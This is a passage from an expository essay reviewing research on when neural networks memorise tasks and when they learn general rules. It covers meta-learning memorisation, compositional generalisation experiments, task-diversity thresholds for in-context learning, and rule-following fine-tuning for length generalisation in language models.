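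- The first is the cost of finding the shared representation. *G* measures how flexible the permitted representations are, by how closely their features can match random noise on the training inputs. *L* limits how sharply a predictor can react to a change in the features. *G* often grows in proportion to √(*nT*), and the whole term then shrinks as 1/√(*nT*).
- The second is the cost of finding each task's own predictor. *Q* measures how flexible the predictors are, and ‖*h*(X̄)‖ is the overall size of the features on the training inputs. This term typically shrinks as 1/√*n*, so extra tasks don't reduce it.
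- The third allows for an unlucky sample and is usually small.

*c*₁ and *c*₂ are fixed constants. With 100 examples per task, increasing the number of tasks from one to 100 would typically reduce the first and third terms to a tenth of their size and leave the second unchanged.

This inequality holds even if the tasks are unrelated, but how related they are affects the lowest achievable average, 𝓔\*. If no single representation suits all the tasks, 𝓔\* is high, and coming close to it is of little use. Maurer and colleagues call it a "hope" that 𝓔\* is small enough to be useful. Their second theorem, which covers new tasks, needs an assumption like Baxter's that the new task comes from the same random source as the training tasks, so it offers no guarantee for a different kind of task.

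The number of tasks needed can also be large. Maurer and colleagues give an example in which each input has *d* dimensions, but only *K* combinations of them matter for any of the tasks. They show that, with *n* examples for each of *T* tasks, sharing beats learning each task separately when *K* is much smaller than *n*, *n* is much smaller than *d*, and *T* is large enough. A *T* much larger than *K*²*d* is sufficient. With five combinations and 500 dimensions, that means far more than 12,500 tasks, though fewer might be enough in practice.

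Both theorems limit average error, and neither is about rules. An average error of 1% over 100 tasks is compatible with complete failure on one of them. The shared representation can also be a better way of comparing cases. Baxter describes a 1998 experiment with Bartlett in which they trained a measure of distance on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others. In this line of work, a new character gets the label of its nearest stored example, so training on many tasks was used for case-based reasoning.

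### When the input gives the task away

The main counter-argument comes from research on meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. For each training task, the model receives labelled examples and must then label new inputs. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can label the new inputs well in training without using the examples.

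One of Yin and colleagues' tasks is to judge how far an object is rotated from its standard position. This position differs between objects, so nobody could do the task for an unfamiliar object without examples. But they trained on only 50 objects, so a network can learn to recognise all 50, remember each one's standard position and ignore the examples. It then does very well in training, even on new pictures of those objects, but badly on any other object.

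Yin and colleagues call this complete memorisation. They define it by the condition

$$I(\hat{y}^{*};\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*},\theta)=0$$

where ŷ\* is the prediction, 𝓓 the task's examples, x\* the new input and θ what the model learned from the training tasks. *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The condition says that, for a given input and a given trained model, changing the examples would make no difference to the prediction.

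A model can't do well this way if the tasks are mutually exclusive, meaning that no single model can solve all of them from the new inputs alone. For example, suppose one task labels green shapes 1 and purple shapes 2, and another does the opposite. A green circle then has no fixed label, and the model has to use the examples to determine which label applies. Chan and colleagues made their tasks mutually exclusive by reassigning the labels in every training sequence.

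Yin and colleagues measured this effect with a standard test in which a model sees one example each of 20 handwritten characters and then classifies new examples of them. Labels are normally shuffled for every task, but Yin and colleagues gave each character one permanent label. MAML, a widely used method that adjusts the network's weights slightly for each task, classified only 7.8% of characters correctly in new tasks, where guessing would give 5%. Accuracy rose to 83.3% when the researchers added a penalty on the amount of information stored in the weights that MAML does not adjust.

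In another experiment, the models had to learn wave-shaped curves of different heights from a few points on each. They managed this easily until Yin and colleagues added a code to the input that showed which of the 20 training heights the curve had. The code made it unnecessary to learn from the points, so the models relied on it and did badly on new curves, which came with a random code.

Ordinary weight decay did not solve the problem. On the rotated objects, it lowered one method's error from 8.48 to 6.86, compared with 2.89 for the special penalty. This limits what we can conclude from Varma and colleagues' results. Perhaps memorising 50 standard positions requires such small weights that weight decay hardly discourages it, as with a training set below the critical size. The networks that memorised also had lower training error than those that used the examples, so fitting the training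 data did not discourage memorising.

This objection applies to language models because an instruction such as "translate this into French" identifies the task. A model trained on dozens of such tasks could learn a separate solution for each, with no pressure to find anything the tasks have in common. Some of these solutions might be good rules for their own tasks, so the objection doesn't show that the model would reason from cases within a task.

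Researchers also can't always make tasks exclusive. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions based on a patient's symptoms and medical history, with each patient as a separate task. Researchers can't shuffle which drug treats which symptom, so the system may learn to recognise the patients it trained on and ignore their histories. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) also notes that exclusive tasks are often hard to guarantee, and proposes another penalty for when they can't be.

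### Words that keep changing their meaning

In 2023, Lake and Baroni applied the idea of contradictory tasks to language in a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model reads instructions in made-up words and has to produce a row of coloured circles. A few examples might show that "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" means three green circles and "zup" means a red circle. The model should then answer "zup fep" with three red circles.

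Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 different sets of word meanings, changing the set with each training episode. Memorising what "dax" meant in one episode therefore didn't help in the next. The model had to infer the meanings from the examples in each episode and combine them. After training, it could follow new instructions under sets of meanings it had never met, and Lake and Baroni report that it did so about as systematically as people.

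Mondorf and colleagues extended the method to pictures. Each puzzle shows one or two coloured objects on a 10-by-10 grid. In one episode, objects of a certain shape might rotate, objects of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and objects with a certain neighbour might grow to the left. The model sees six examples with one of these clues and six with two, then has to apply all three together. The clues change meaning between episodes. The test episodes also require combinations of three changes, such as moving, rotating and growing, that did not appear in training.

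As a comparison, the researchers set an easier version in which the examples already showed the same three changes together. The figures are the share of grids that each model got exactly right:

| Model | Examples show all three changes together | Examples show only one or two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on changing episodes | 99.9% | 78.3% |
| 8-billion-weight puzzle model | 95.7% | 0.7% |
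| Same model, also trained on the examples in the test episodes | not tested | 78.2% |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |

The small transformer, which has only 5.7 million weights, averaged 86.7% on the harder version when Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment with four different divisions of the data. The language models did much better when they had examples of the exact combination they needed, as we'd expect if they rely on similar cases. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had not trained on the puzzles, whereas the small transformer had trained on more than 80,000 episodes. The comparison therefore shows what this kind of training can do, but we can learn little from it about current language models.

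The small transformer also relied somewhat on similar examples. When Mondorf and colleagues left out the six examples with a single change, average accuracy fell to 75.3%. When they left out the six with two changes, which are closer to the test item, it fell to 21.0% and varied greatly between divisions of the data. A model that had fully learned how changes combine should usually manage with only single changes, though Mondorf and colleagues think that going straight from one change to three may simply be harder. The meanings changed throughout their experiments, so the results don't isolate how much the changing meanings contributed.

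Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that such tests leave out much of what makes combining familiar parts hard. In Lake and Baroni's test, the parts hardly affect each other, so "fep" triples whatever comes before it. In others, including Mondorf and colleagues', the input already indicates which operations to carry out.

Qi and colleagues built a puzzle without these simplifications. The model is given two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block. Later moves can partly undo earlier ones. The researchers trained seven transformers on 30 million puzzles. The largest solved 79.6% of new ordinary puzzles, but only 55.3% of a set with many puzzles whose moves largely cancel out. The gap remained when they compared puzzles with the same number of moves.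 It almost disappeared when they limited how much the moves interfered, or gave the model every move except the last.

A model can therefore be good at combining independent parts and still struggle when the parts interact. But each move in these puzzles always had the same effect, so Qi and colleagues did not test whether changing the rules between episodes would help.

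## How many tasks does it take before a network stops memorising them?

There is no general answer, and for language models it isn't clear how to count the tasks. In controlled experiments, small transformers have needed from about a hundred to tens of thousands of tasks before they favoured a method that also works on new ones. Some went back to memorising when training continued. The variety of tasks also matters, because a network can train on thousands of similar tasks and still fail on one that is unlike them.

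### Two ideal predictors

The clearest experiments use linear functions, which multiply each input number by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts that each contained examples from one function, followed by a new input whose output the transformer had to predict. The functions came from a fixed pool, but every prompt had new inputs and new random noise added to the outputs, so a network could memorise the functions but not the prompts.

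For such simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible predictions. A learner that knows the pool by heart should check how well each function fits the examples in the prompt, and average the functions accordingly:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}$$

*M* is the number of functions in the pool, *w*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of coefficients of function *i*, *E*ᵢ is its total squared error on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A function's share *p*ᵢ falls exponentially as its error grows, much as a stored example's influence falls with distance in the exemplar formula Nosofsky used, except that the stored cases here are whole functions.

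If the coefficients can be any numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best method is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

*X* holds the inputs in the prompt, *y* holds their outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which helps prevent overfitting to noise. The pool doesn't appear in this formula.

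Suppose there is only one input, so that each function is just a slope, and the pool contains the slopes 1 and 3. The noise variance is 0.25. The prompt comes from a new function with a slope of 1.8, and its examples happen to contain no noise. The two predictors then estimate the slope as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 0.00 |
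| *x* = 1, *y* = 1.8 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 1.8 and *x* = 2, *y* = 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

After two examples, the memorising predictor uses a slope of 1, because the true slope of 1.8 is closer to 1 than to 3. For an input of 3, it predicts 3.0 and ridge regression predicts 5.1, while the correct output is 5.4. With more examples, the ridge regression slope would move closer to 1.8, while the memorising predictor's slope would stay at 1.

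The memorising predictor is more accurate than ridge regression on functions from the pool. If the true slope is 3, the memorising predictor estimates it as 2.999 after the single example *x* = 1, *y* = 3, while ridge regression estimates 2.4. No method can have a lower average error on the training functions, so a network that minimises its training error should make the same predictions as the memorising predictor.

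This is case-based reasoning about whole tasks. If an experimenter took the slope 3 out of the pool, the memorising predictor would fail on prompts from that function, while ridge regression would do as well as before. But the memorising predictor still needs the examples in the prompt to recognise the function, so this is less extreme than the complete memorisation Yin and colleagues described, in which a model ignores the examples.

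### A threshold in the number of functions

In their main experiments, Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from random weights, on 128 million prompts each, and varied the number of functions in the pool. Each function had eight inputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples.

With up to about 64 functions in the pool, the transformer did as well as the memorising predictor on functions from the pool and badly on new ones. As the pool grew, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better than the memorising predictor on new functions, and with a large enough pool it matched ridge regression.

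Training the network on more prompts from the same pool of functions reveals the threshold. With pools of about 1,000 to 16,000 functions, extra training moved the network away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it helps the network memorise. With 32,768 functions or more, extra training moved it closer, even though each function in the 32,768-function pool had already appeared in about 3,900 prompts, and in four times as many in the largest runs. Raventós and colleagues therefore put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Above it, the network does worse on its training functions than it could by memorising them.

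Limited capacity doesn't obviously explain the switch. A transformer of this shape has roughly 1.6 million weights, which at Morris and colleagues' 3.5 bits per weight would leave about 21 bits for each coefficient in a pool of 32,768 functions. But the network also has to compare the stored functions with the prompt, and capacity did matter in a smaller, four-layer transformer. Its threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions and rose when the researchers made the network wider or deeper. Widening the eight-layer network made no difference.

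Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. The threshold appeared even without weight decay, so Raventós and colleagues suspect that something else in training also favours the general solution. In Varma and colleagues' experiments on clock addition, by contrast, the strength of the weight decay hardly affected the outcome.

### Could the pool simply be dense enough?

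A large pool of training functions also helps the memorising predictor on new functions, because one of the stored functions is then likely to be close to the new one. If this fully explained the transformer's success, that success would still depend on similar cases.

Raventós and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation. At the threshold, the transformer did about as well as ridge regression on new functions, while the memorising predictor still did much worse. The transformer also did better than a blurred version of the memorising predictor, which treats each stored function as the centre of a cloud of possible functions. This was true even when the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on new functions.

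Covering the space of possible functions takes exponentially more functions as inputs are added, but the threshold only doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from roughly 16,000 functions for eight inputs to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. With a pool of about a million functions, the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as the researchers added inputs, while the transformer stayed close to it.

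The transformer might also just have needed more time to memorise, so Raventós and colleagues trained the four-layer network four times as long. With small pools, it approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorising. Quadrupling the pool roughly doubled the time it took to turn back. With more than 1,024 functions, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. The longer runs didn't change the threshold.

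### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the training data and how complicated it is. They treat a network's output as a mixture of the memorising predictor and a generalising one, which for linear functions is ridge regression. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

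$$\eta=\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}})-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr)$$

*n* is the amount of training, *L* is a predictor's average error on the training data, and *K* is its complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated *K* by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and taking the smallest compressed size. They fitted the other three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' predictions.

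Early in training *n* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As training continues, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more and eventually outweighs its extra complexity, so the network switches to memorising. A larger pool delays this switch because the memorising predictor has a longer list to store, and because its advantage in fit shrinks as the pool becomes more like the full range of functions. For example, if α were 0.5, doubling the gap in complexity and halving the gap in fit would mean the switch came after 16 times as much training.

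Wurgaft and colleagues found that this account fit three kinds of task: linear functions, classification, and a game in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the mix of colours. With medium-sized pools of tasks, networks typically generalised first and memorised later. On linear functions, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions with only three fitted numbers. However, in three of the classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the generalising predictor's complexity by five to get a good match. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased.

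Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that above the threshold a network only gets closer to ridge regression. They use a relative distance, where 0 means that the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 that it matches the memorising one:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

Here *h* is the network, *G* the generalising predictor, *M* the memorising one and *d* the distance between two sets of predictions. Suppose *G* and *M* are 0.25 apart, and during training the network's distance from *G* falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from *M* falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The network has moved closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.10 to 0.26, towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern with linear functions and think the network would probably turn away from ridge regression given enough time.

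That would make the threshold depend on how long the network is trained, but the evidence is limited. The pools had 256 and 512 functions, and training lasted 100,000 steps. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, which used different networks and more noise, pools of that size were far below the threshold, so a slow drift towards memorising wouldn't contradict their results. Extrapolating the drift is also risky, because when Wurgaft and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, it tended to level off before memorising was complete. Under their formula, the switch could also take practically for ever when the pool is so large that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

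### Generalising for a while

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), suggests there are two thresholds, with different causes. Each task is a Markov chain, which generates a sequence by choosing each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous symbol. Each chain has ten symbols and its own table of probabilities. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence from one chain in the pool and predicts the next symbol.

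At first the network only learns how common each symbol is in the sequence. What happens next depends on the number of chains:

| Chains in the pool | Behaviour as training continues |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 94 | the network memorises the chains |
| about 94 to about 7,000 | it learns a general method, then memorises the chains |
| more than about 7,000 | it learns the general method and apparently keeps it |

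A network using the general method finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts whatever tended to follow them. A network that memorises averages information from the whole sequence into a single internal vector, which identifies the chain, and then retrieves that chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by copying the vector from one chain's sequence into the network while it processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted using the first chain's probabilities.

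The threshold at 94 reflects which happens first, memorising the chains or learning the general method. The mechanism for the general method takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, and networks either learned the general method quickly or not at all. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

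The figure of 7,000 is much less certain, because it is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept the general method before memorising began to pay off, and found that this time grew roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(K^{*}-K)^{2}}$$

where *K* is the number of chains and *K*\* is the threshold, which they estimated by fitting the curve. If *K*\* is 7,000, the general method should last about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that networks memorised, puts the threshold at about 5,000.

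Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one layer from the part that turns the internal vector into probabilities cut the threshold to a tenth of its previous value. The part that encodes the sequence mattered little. So these networks seem to find it easier to recognise thousands of chains than to recall the probabilities for each one.

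Attempts to derive such thresholds mathematically rely on even simpler networks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) works out the entire course of training for a network with one simplified attention layer. For functions with eight inputs, the network has only 72 relevant weights, and fewer than 72 training prompts can't determine them all. But every training prompt has its own function, so we can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data.

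*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) does separate them, and also allows the functions to be nonlinear. It compares a network that transforms the inputs in a fixed way before attention with one that learns a transformation to apply afterwards. The fixed version can do better on functions from the pool if the pool is small and there is plenty of training. The version that learns its transformation usually needs fewer prompts to reach a low error. Two networks trained on the same pool can therefore differ in how much they memorise and how much they generalise.

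### How widely the tasks are spread

All these experiments draw new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. They resemble a random split of the addition table more than Hu and colleagues' block test, because they don't leave a whole region of tasks out of training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) did leave out a region.

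They used linear functions with ten inputs and represented each function by its coefficients, as a vector of length 1, so every function is a point on a sphere. They picked one point, trained transformers only on functions within a certain angle of it, and then tested them on functions from the whole sphere. The training functions cover half the sphere at 90° and all of it at 180°.

Transformers trained on a narrow range of functions did well inside that range and badly outside it. Once the range reached about 120° (about 135° with noisy outputs), they did well everywhere, even on functions with nearly the opposite coefficients to the central one. A predictor built on the assumption that every function came from the training range could not do well outside it, because its estimates would always stay inside.

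The region left out of training is smaller than the angles suggest. With ten inputs, functions within 120° of the centre make up about 94% of the sphere, and those within 135° more than 99%. Still, when the range was 120°, the functions opposite the centre were at least 55° from anything in training, so the network couldn't have relied on close neighbours. With three inputs, where a range of 120° covers only 75% of the sphere, Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle. The angle was also about the same when they used two or three layers instead of ten.

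One transformer that failed was trained on a range of 90°, which covers half the sphere. Every function in the other half is a function from the training half with its signs reversed, so ridge regression would handle both halves equally well. The transformer instead learned a method suited to the half it was trained on. With few examples in the prompt, narrowly trained networks did better within their training range than ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the σ² term.

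To compare the effects of the range and number of training functions, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 functions spread over ranges of 15° to 180°. Some networks failed on new functions even inside the training range, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. Networks trained on a narrow range failed outside it, even with the largest pools. A wider range helped only when there were enough functions to fill it. When a small pool was spread over a wide range, the functions were so far apart that networks did badly on new ones between them.

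Goddard and colleagues also mention tests that transformers have failed, including one by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which the coefficients of the test functions were at right angles to all those in training. This resembles the missing column facts in addition. If no training function depends on a certain combination of inputs, the training data contain no evidence that this combination can matter.

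### From linear functions to language

We can't use these thresholds to estimate how many tasks a language model needs. Meta-RFFT, for example, trains on 76 tasks first, but those tasks aren't comparable to 16,384 linear functions that differ only in eight coefficients. One language task may involve several procedures, and two tasks with different names may need the same one. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure how diverse they are.

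The new tasks in these experiments also closely resemble the training tasks. A transformer that has learned ridge regression has a general method for linear functions, but that method doesn't help it sort a list or answer a question about a story. The results show that training on many tasks from one family can lead a network to learn a rule for that family, but not that training on many families makes a network more likely to use rules in general.

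The tasks also have no wording, so the experiments can't directly test whether variety stops a network from relying on surface text. The networks had to work out from the examples which function or chain they were seeing, whereas an instruction to a language model usually names the task. In the experiment by Gibson and colleagues, telling part of the network which chain it was seeing raised the number of chains needed for the general method from about 94 to roughly a thousand. If instructions have a similar effect, a language model may need far more tasks than one that has to identify each task from examples.

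## Does practice at following rules carry over to a new task?

Practice at following rules does carry over to a new task, at least when the tasks consist of simple repeated steps. A language model that has practised running short programs on dozens of tasks can learn a new task from short examples and then solve much longer instances of it. But the practice also gives the model more data and longer examples than the models it was compared with, so the results don't show how much the number of tasks matters. Experiments that train a network on a few chosen tasks suggest that having closely related tasks matters more than having many different ones.

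### A program in the prompt

When Hu and colleagues' models failed the block test even with a scratchpad, the researchers suspected that a scratchpad shows a model the steps of a calculation without the reasons for them. They compare this to teaching children addition only by showing them examples. Rule-following fine-tuning (RFFT) instead puts the rule in the prompt, usually as a short Python program. The model learns to copy each line of the program before applying it, and to write how the line changes the numbers.

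For 59+13, the program treats each number as a list of digits, [5, 9] and [1, 3]. It then repeats a loop for as long as either list has digits left:

| Pass through the loop | Digits taken off the ends | Total, including the carry | Result so far | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 3 | 9+3+0 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 1 | 5+1+1 = 7 | 72 | 0 |

Before a third pass, the model checks the lists, finds them empty and returns 72.

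A model that answers directly writes only "72". One with a scratchpad writes the column sums, but it must infer that the third number in 9+3+0 is the carry. With RFFT, the model first copies the line "total = digit1 + digit2 + carry" and then fills in the three values. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes each step easier to learn and saves the model from looking back over a long stretch of text.

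### Longer sums

Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 to add numbers with up to five digits, then tested them on longer ones. This tests length generalization, which means solving longer instances of a task than any seen in training. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right with RFFT, compared with less than 40% with a scratchpad. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right after RFFT on 100 examples, over 40 percentage points more than with a scratchpad.

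These scores suggest that the models rarely made mistakes. If errors occur at a constant rate per column, a model that scores 91.1% on nine-digit numbers gets about 99% of columns right, while one that scores 40% would get about 90% right.

GPT-3.5 could already do some addition, though. Even when it answered directly, it got 46.2% of fifteen-digit sums right. With 100 training examples, it did worse with a scratchpad than without one, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the scratchpad interfered with how it already added. A direct answer starts with the highest digit and a scratchpad starts with the lowest, so the model had to replace one method with another. With 5,000 scratchpad examples, it did much better. The gap of 40 points therefore partly reflects how quickly GPT-3.5 learned each format, rather than how well it could eventually use it.

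The remaining errors came from handling the lists. Hu and colleagues found that the models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out wrongly. For example, removing the last digit from [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7] should leave six digits, but in rare cases a model wrote only the first five. Such errors became more common as the numbers grew. Hu and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes when they copy long numbers.

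This kind of error shows which part of the method is still hard for the model. Column addition needs only 200 facts, but no short table covers removing the last digit from a list, because the model has to copy all the other digits, and there are 100,000 whole numbers with up to five digits and 900 million with exactly nine. The model therefore needs a general ability to copy lists, including lists it has never seen, and this ability seems to fail first.

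### Reading the program or knowing it by heart

RFFT also changes what the model has to do. It gives the model the rule for addition to carry out, whereas in the block test the model had to find the rule from examples. A model could be good at following a rule and still be unable to discover one by itself.

The model may not even need to read the rule. Every addition prompt contains the same program, so the model could learn the steps from the worked answers and reproduce them from memory. High accuracy on longer sums could result from either reading or memory. Changing one line of the program at test time, for instance so that it adds an extra 1 in every column, would help to tell them apart. A model that read the program would follow the changed line, while one that had memorized the usual steps would add normally.

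In either case, a model that repeats the right steps for numbers of any length follows a rule by Hu and colleagues' definition. But only a model that reads the program could be expected to handle a new program.

Hu and colleagues proposed that following rules is a skill in itself, which a model might learn from varied practice and then apply to new subjects. They based this on finding that stronger models needed fewer examples. Llama-2-7B needed about 150,000 examples to reach nine-digit arithmetic, while GPT-3.5 reached twelve digits with 100. Llama-2-70B also needed fewer examples than Llama-2-7B, and GPT-3.5 needed fewer than the slightly weaker davinci-002. This evidence is only suggestive, because stronger models also know more arithmetic and copy text more reliably.

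Some evidence also came from models without any fine-tuning. When the prompt gave detailed rules, these models could follow them to some extent on unfamiliar tasks, but the rules gave them no advantage on tasks they already knew.

### Practice on dozens of tasks

Meta-RFFT tests this proposal. Hu, Kang and colleagues were partly inspired by research on human experts, who tend to represent a problem by its underlying principle, while novices rely on its superficial features. They hoped that a model trained to follow rules on many tasks would learn a new rule more easily, as an expert might.

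Their February 2025 preprint used 88 tasks, and the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has 86. In the preprint, 74 of the tasks came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The others included tracking a coin as people take turns to flip it or leave it alone, and joining the last letters of the words in a list. For each task, the researchers defined a length, such as the number of people in the coin task or the number of digits in a sum.

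The researchers chose tasks that need many repetitions of an easy step. They left out tasks with a hard step, such as sorting a whole list at once or taking a square root, because a model could fail on those even if it followed the rule perfectly. Most of the programs therefore have a similar structure, with a loop that works through a list and updates a few values. This similarity makes practice on one task more likely to help with another, but it also means the results apply to a fairly narrow family of tasks.

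Training had two stages:

| | First stage | Adaptation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 76 tasks, not including the new one | the new task only | the new task |
| Lengths | 1 to 15 | 1 to 5 | up to 30 |
| Examples | roughly 180,000 to 205,000 | 5,000 | 100 for each length |

In the preprint, Hu, Kang and colleagues set aside twelve new tasks, eight from LeetCode and four about numbers. The tasks included moving all the zeros in a list to the end, checking whether a text reads the same backwards, and adding two whole numbers. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained on a large amount of text. For comparison, they also took the same models straight to the adaptation stage and trained them to answer directly, use a scratchpad, or follow the program as in ordinary RFFT.

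With Meta-RFFT, the smaller model's accuracy fell fairly slowly as the inputs grew longer, while it fell much more with the other methods. The larger model's accuracy with Meta-RFFT hardly fell up to length 30, six times the length of the longest example it was given of the new task.

Ordinary RFFT was less reliable than the addition results suggest. On some of the new tasks, models that used a scratchpad, or even answered directly, did better than models trained with RFFT. Putting a program in the prompt and fine-tuning on one task therefore does not ensure length generalization.

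### Thirty-digit addition

The best-known result comes from the published version of *Beyond Single-Task* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that its larger model got 95% of thirty-digit sums right. That model was first trained without addition, then adapted on sums of one to five digits. DeepSeek-R1 got 72% and QwQ-32B got 32%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the model that scored 95%.

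But the three models do not seem to have had the same training. Hu, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on addition, and it had also practised carrying out programs on dozens of other tasks. They mention no such training for the two reasoning models in the summary that gives these scores. The comparison shows that a medium-sized model can beat much larger general-purpose models at a task it was trained on. Comparing it with the same Qwen model after ordinary RFFT on addition is a fairer test of what practice on other tasks adds.

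The difference between 95% and 72% is also smaller than it looks. If each model slips at a constant rate, we can work out how often it gets a single column right:

| Model | Thirty-digit sums right | Implied share of columns right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with Meta-RFFT | 95% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32% | 96.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have used the correct rule and made about one more slip per hundred columns than the model with Meta-RFFT. The scores don't show that one model reasons from rules and the other from cases. It would be more informative to know whether each model's accuracy falls gradually with length or collapses.

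Addition was "never seen" only in the sense that the first stage left it out. Qwen2.5's original training data surely included many sums, and probably many LeetCode problems too, since people discuss them widely online.

### Losing count

Hu, Kang and colleagues found that many errors came from running a loop the wrong number of times. Some models stopped too early, while others never left the loop and repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The error can be measured as a percentage of the correct count, so a model that stops after 27 repetitions instead of 30 is off by 10%. By this kind of measure, models trained with Meta-RFFT were much closer to the correct count than models trained with ordinary RFFT.

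The researchers conclude that the first stage teaches models to keep track of loops, a skill the models can then use in new tasks. This is plausible, since nearly all the tasks have loops. It is also a more specific claim than that the models get better at following rules in general.

However, the loop results may have a simpler explanation. A model trained only on the new task had never seen an input longer than five. Its examples all fit the rule "stop when the list is empty", but they also fit "stop when the list is empty or after five passes". The second rule is a loop version of quus, the made-up function that agrees with addition only on small numbers. The first stage included inputs of up to length 15, so a model that had gone through it had plenty of evidence against stopping at five.

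The model with Meta-RFFT had therefore already trained on ten of the 25 test lengths, 6 to 15, in other tasks. Length 30 is six times the longest length it trained on in the new task, but only twice the longest in the first stage.

Hu, Kang and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that Meta-RFFT simply helps a model fit the examples of the new task better. Models with Meta-RFFT began adaptation with a lower training error because they had already learned the format, but on most tasks they ended with a training error similar to that of models with ordinary RFFT. The researchers then tested the models with Meta-RFFT after only 60 of the 156 adaptation steps, or fewer than 2,000 examples. These models fitted the training examples less well than the fully trained models with ordinary RFFT on every new task, but still did better on long inputs.

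This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the first stage rather than from a closer fit to the new task. It doesn't show which part of the first stage produced the advantage.

### The same rule in ordinary English

Hu, Kang and colleagues expected training on several tasks to reduce overfitting to the text of any one of them. Their main tests can't confirm this, because these change the length of the input but not the wording of the task. A model sees the same instructions and program for a task during adaptation and testing, so it could depend heavily on their wording and still do well.

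One experiment did change the wording. The task was to add up the digits of a number, then the digits of the result, and so on until one digit is left, so 32 gives 5. The first stage used only Python programs, as before. For adaptation and testing, the researchers wrote the rule as a numbered list in English, so that "sum += num % 10" became "Find the last digit of the number and add it to sum."

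Models trained with Meta-RFFT still did much better than models trained with ordinary RFFT at lengths from 12 to 30. The researchers take this as a sign that the first stage taught something more general than how to handle particular Python statements. That much seems right, because the English rule didn't contain those statements.

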